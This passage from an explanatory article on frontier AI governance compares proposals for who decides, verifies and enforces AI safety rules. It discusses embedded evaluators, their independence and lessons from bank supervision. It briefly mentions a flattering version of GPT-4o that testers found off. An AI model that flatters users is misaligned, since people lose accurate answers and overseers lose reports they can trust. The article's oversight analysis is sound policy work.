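Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN.

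| Proposal | Who decides | Who verifies | Who enforces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's five principles | A federal agency | Government testers, licensed outsiders and embedded evaluators | A regulator able to block training, use or release |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Its embedded evaluators could, if it let them | Nobody |
| OpenAI's tiers | "Society" | Not stated | Not stated |
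| Hassabis's 2023 suggestion | International bodies, with details left open | An auditor like the IAEA | Governments, if it worked like the IAEA |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | Licensed independent organisations | The commerce secretary, with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience |

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's plan relies heavily on embedded evaluators. In September he gave them the jobs of checking that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to judge whether its training methods, as well as its finished models, are safe. In October Anthropic agreed to assessment by METR, which published its findings on AI-assisted research in November. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will also allow at least some form of embedded evaluators.

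Employee-like access matters because an employee sees more than the documents a company prepares for outsiders. Someone who could read OpenAI's internal messages in April 2025 might have learned before the launch that expert testers found the flattering version of GPT-4o slightly off. thezvi doubts that either company is giving evaluators all the access it promised, because real access is expensive and annoying for a company with trade secrets to protect. Evaluators can't judge a training method if the company won't let them see it, though the worry about secrets is legitimate.

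Evaluators also need to be able to report bad news without losing income. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became much more honest when factories no longer chose or paid them. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework proposed something similar in June. The Decoder reports that evaluators would have no financial ties to the developer, and that a system of ratings and assignments would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. The October draft bill was weaker because it let companies pay their own evaluators. It would be better to charge every frontier developer a compulsory fee for evaluations and have a regulator assign the evaluators.

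METR has in the past refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but an evaluator who works by invitation still needs the company's goodwill to be invited back, and may soften a report to keep it.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, keeps examiners at the largest national banks all year. The banks pay for this through compulsory fees, but they can't dismiss the examiners. If an examiner finds something dangerous, the regulator can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its executives. Today's AI evaluators have some of the examiners' access but none of these powers. Under Amodei's proposed law, evaluators could take their findings to a regulator able to block a model.

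Bank supervision also shows what can go wrong. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and he found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors hadn't made the bank fix its problems quickly enough.

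AI evaluators should move between companies every few years, before they come to see the staff as colleagues. Their warnings should have deadlines, with automatic consequences if the company misses them. For example, if an evaluator finds on day 50 of a 60-day wait that the records of how staff used the new model are incomplete, the wait should continue until the company has fixed them.
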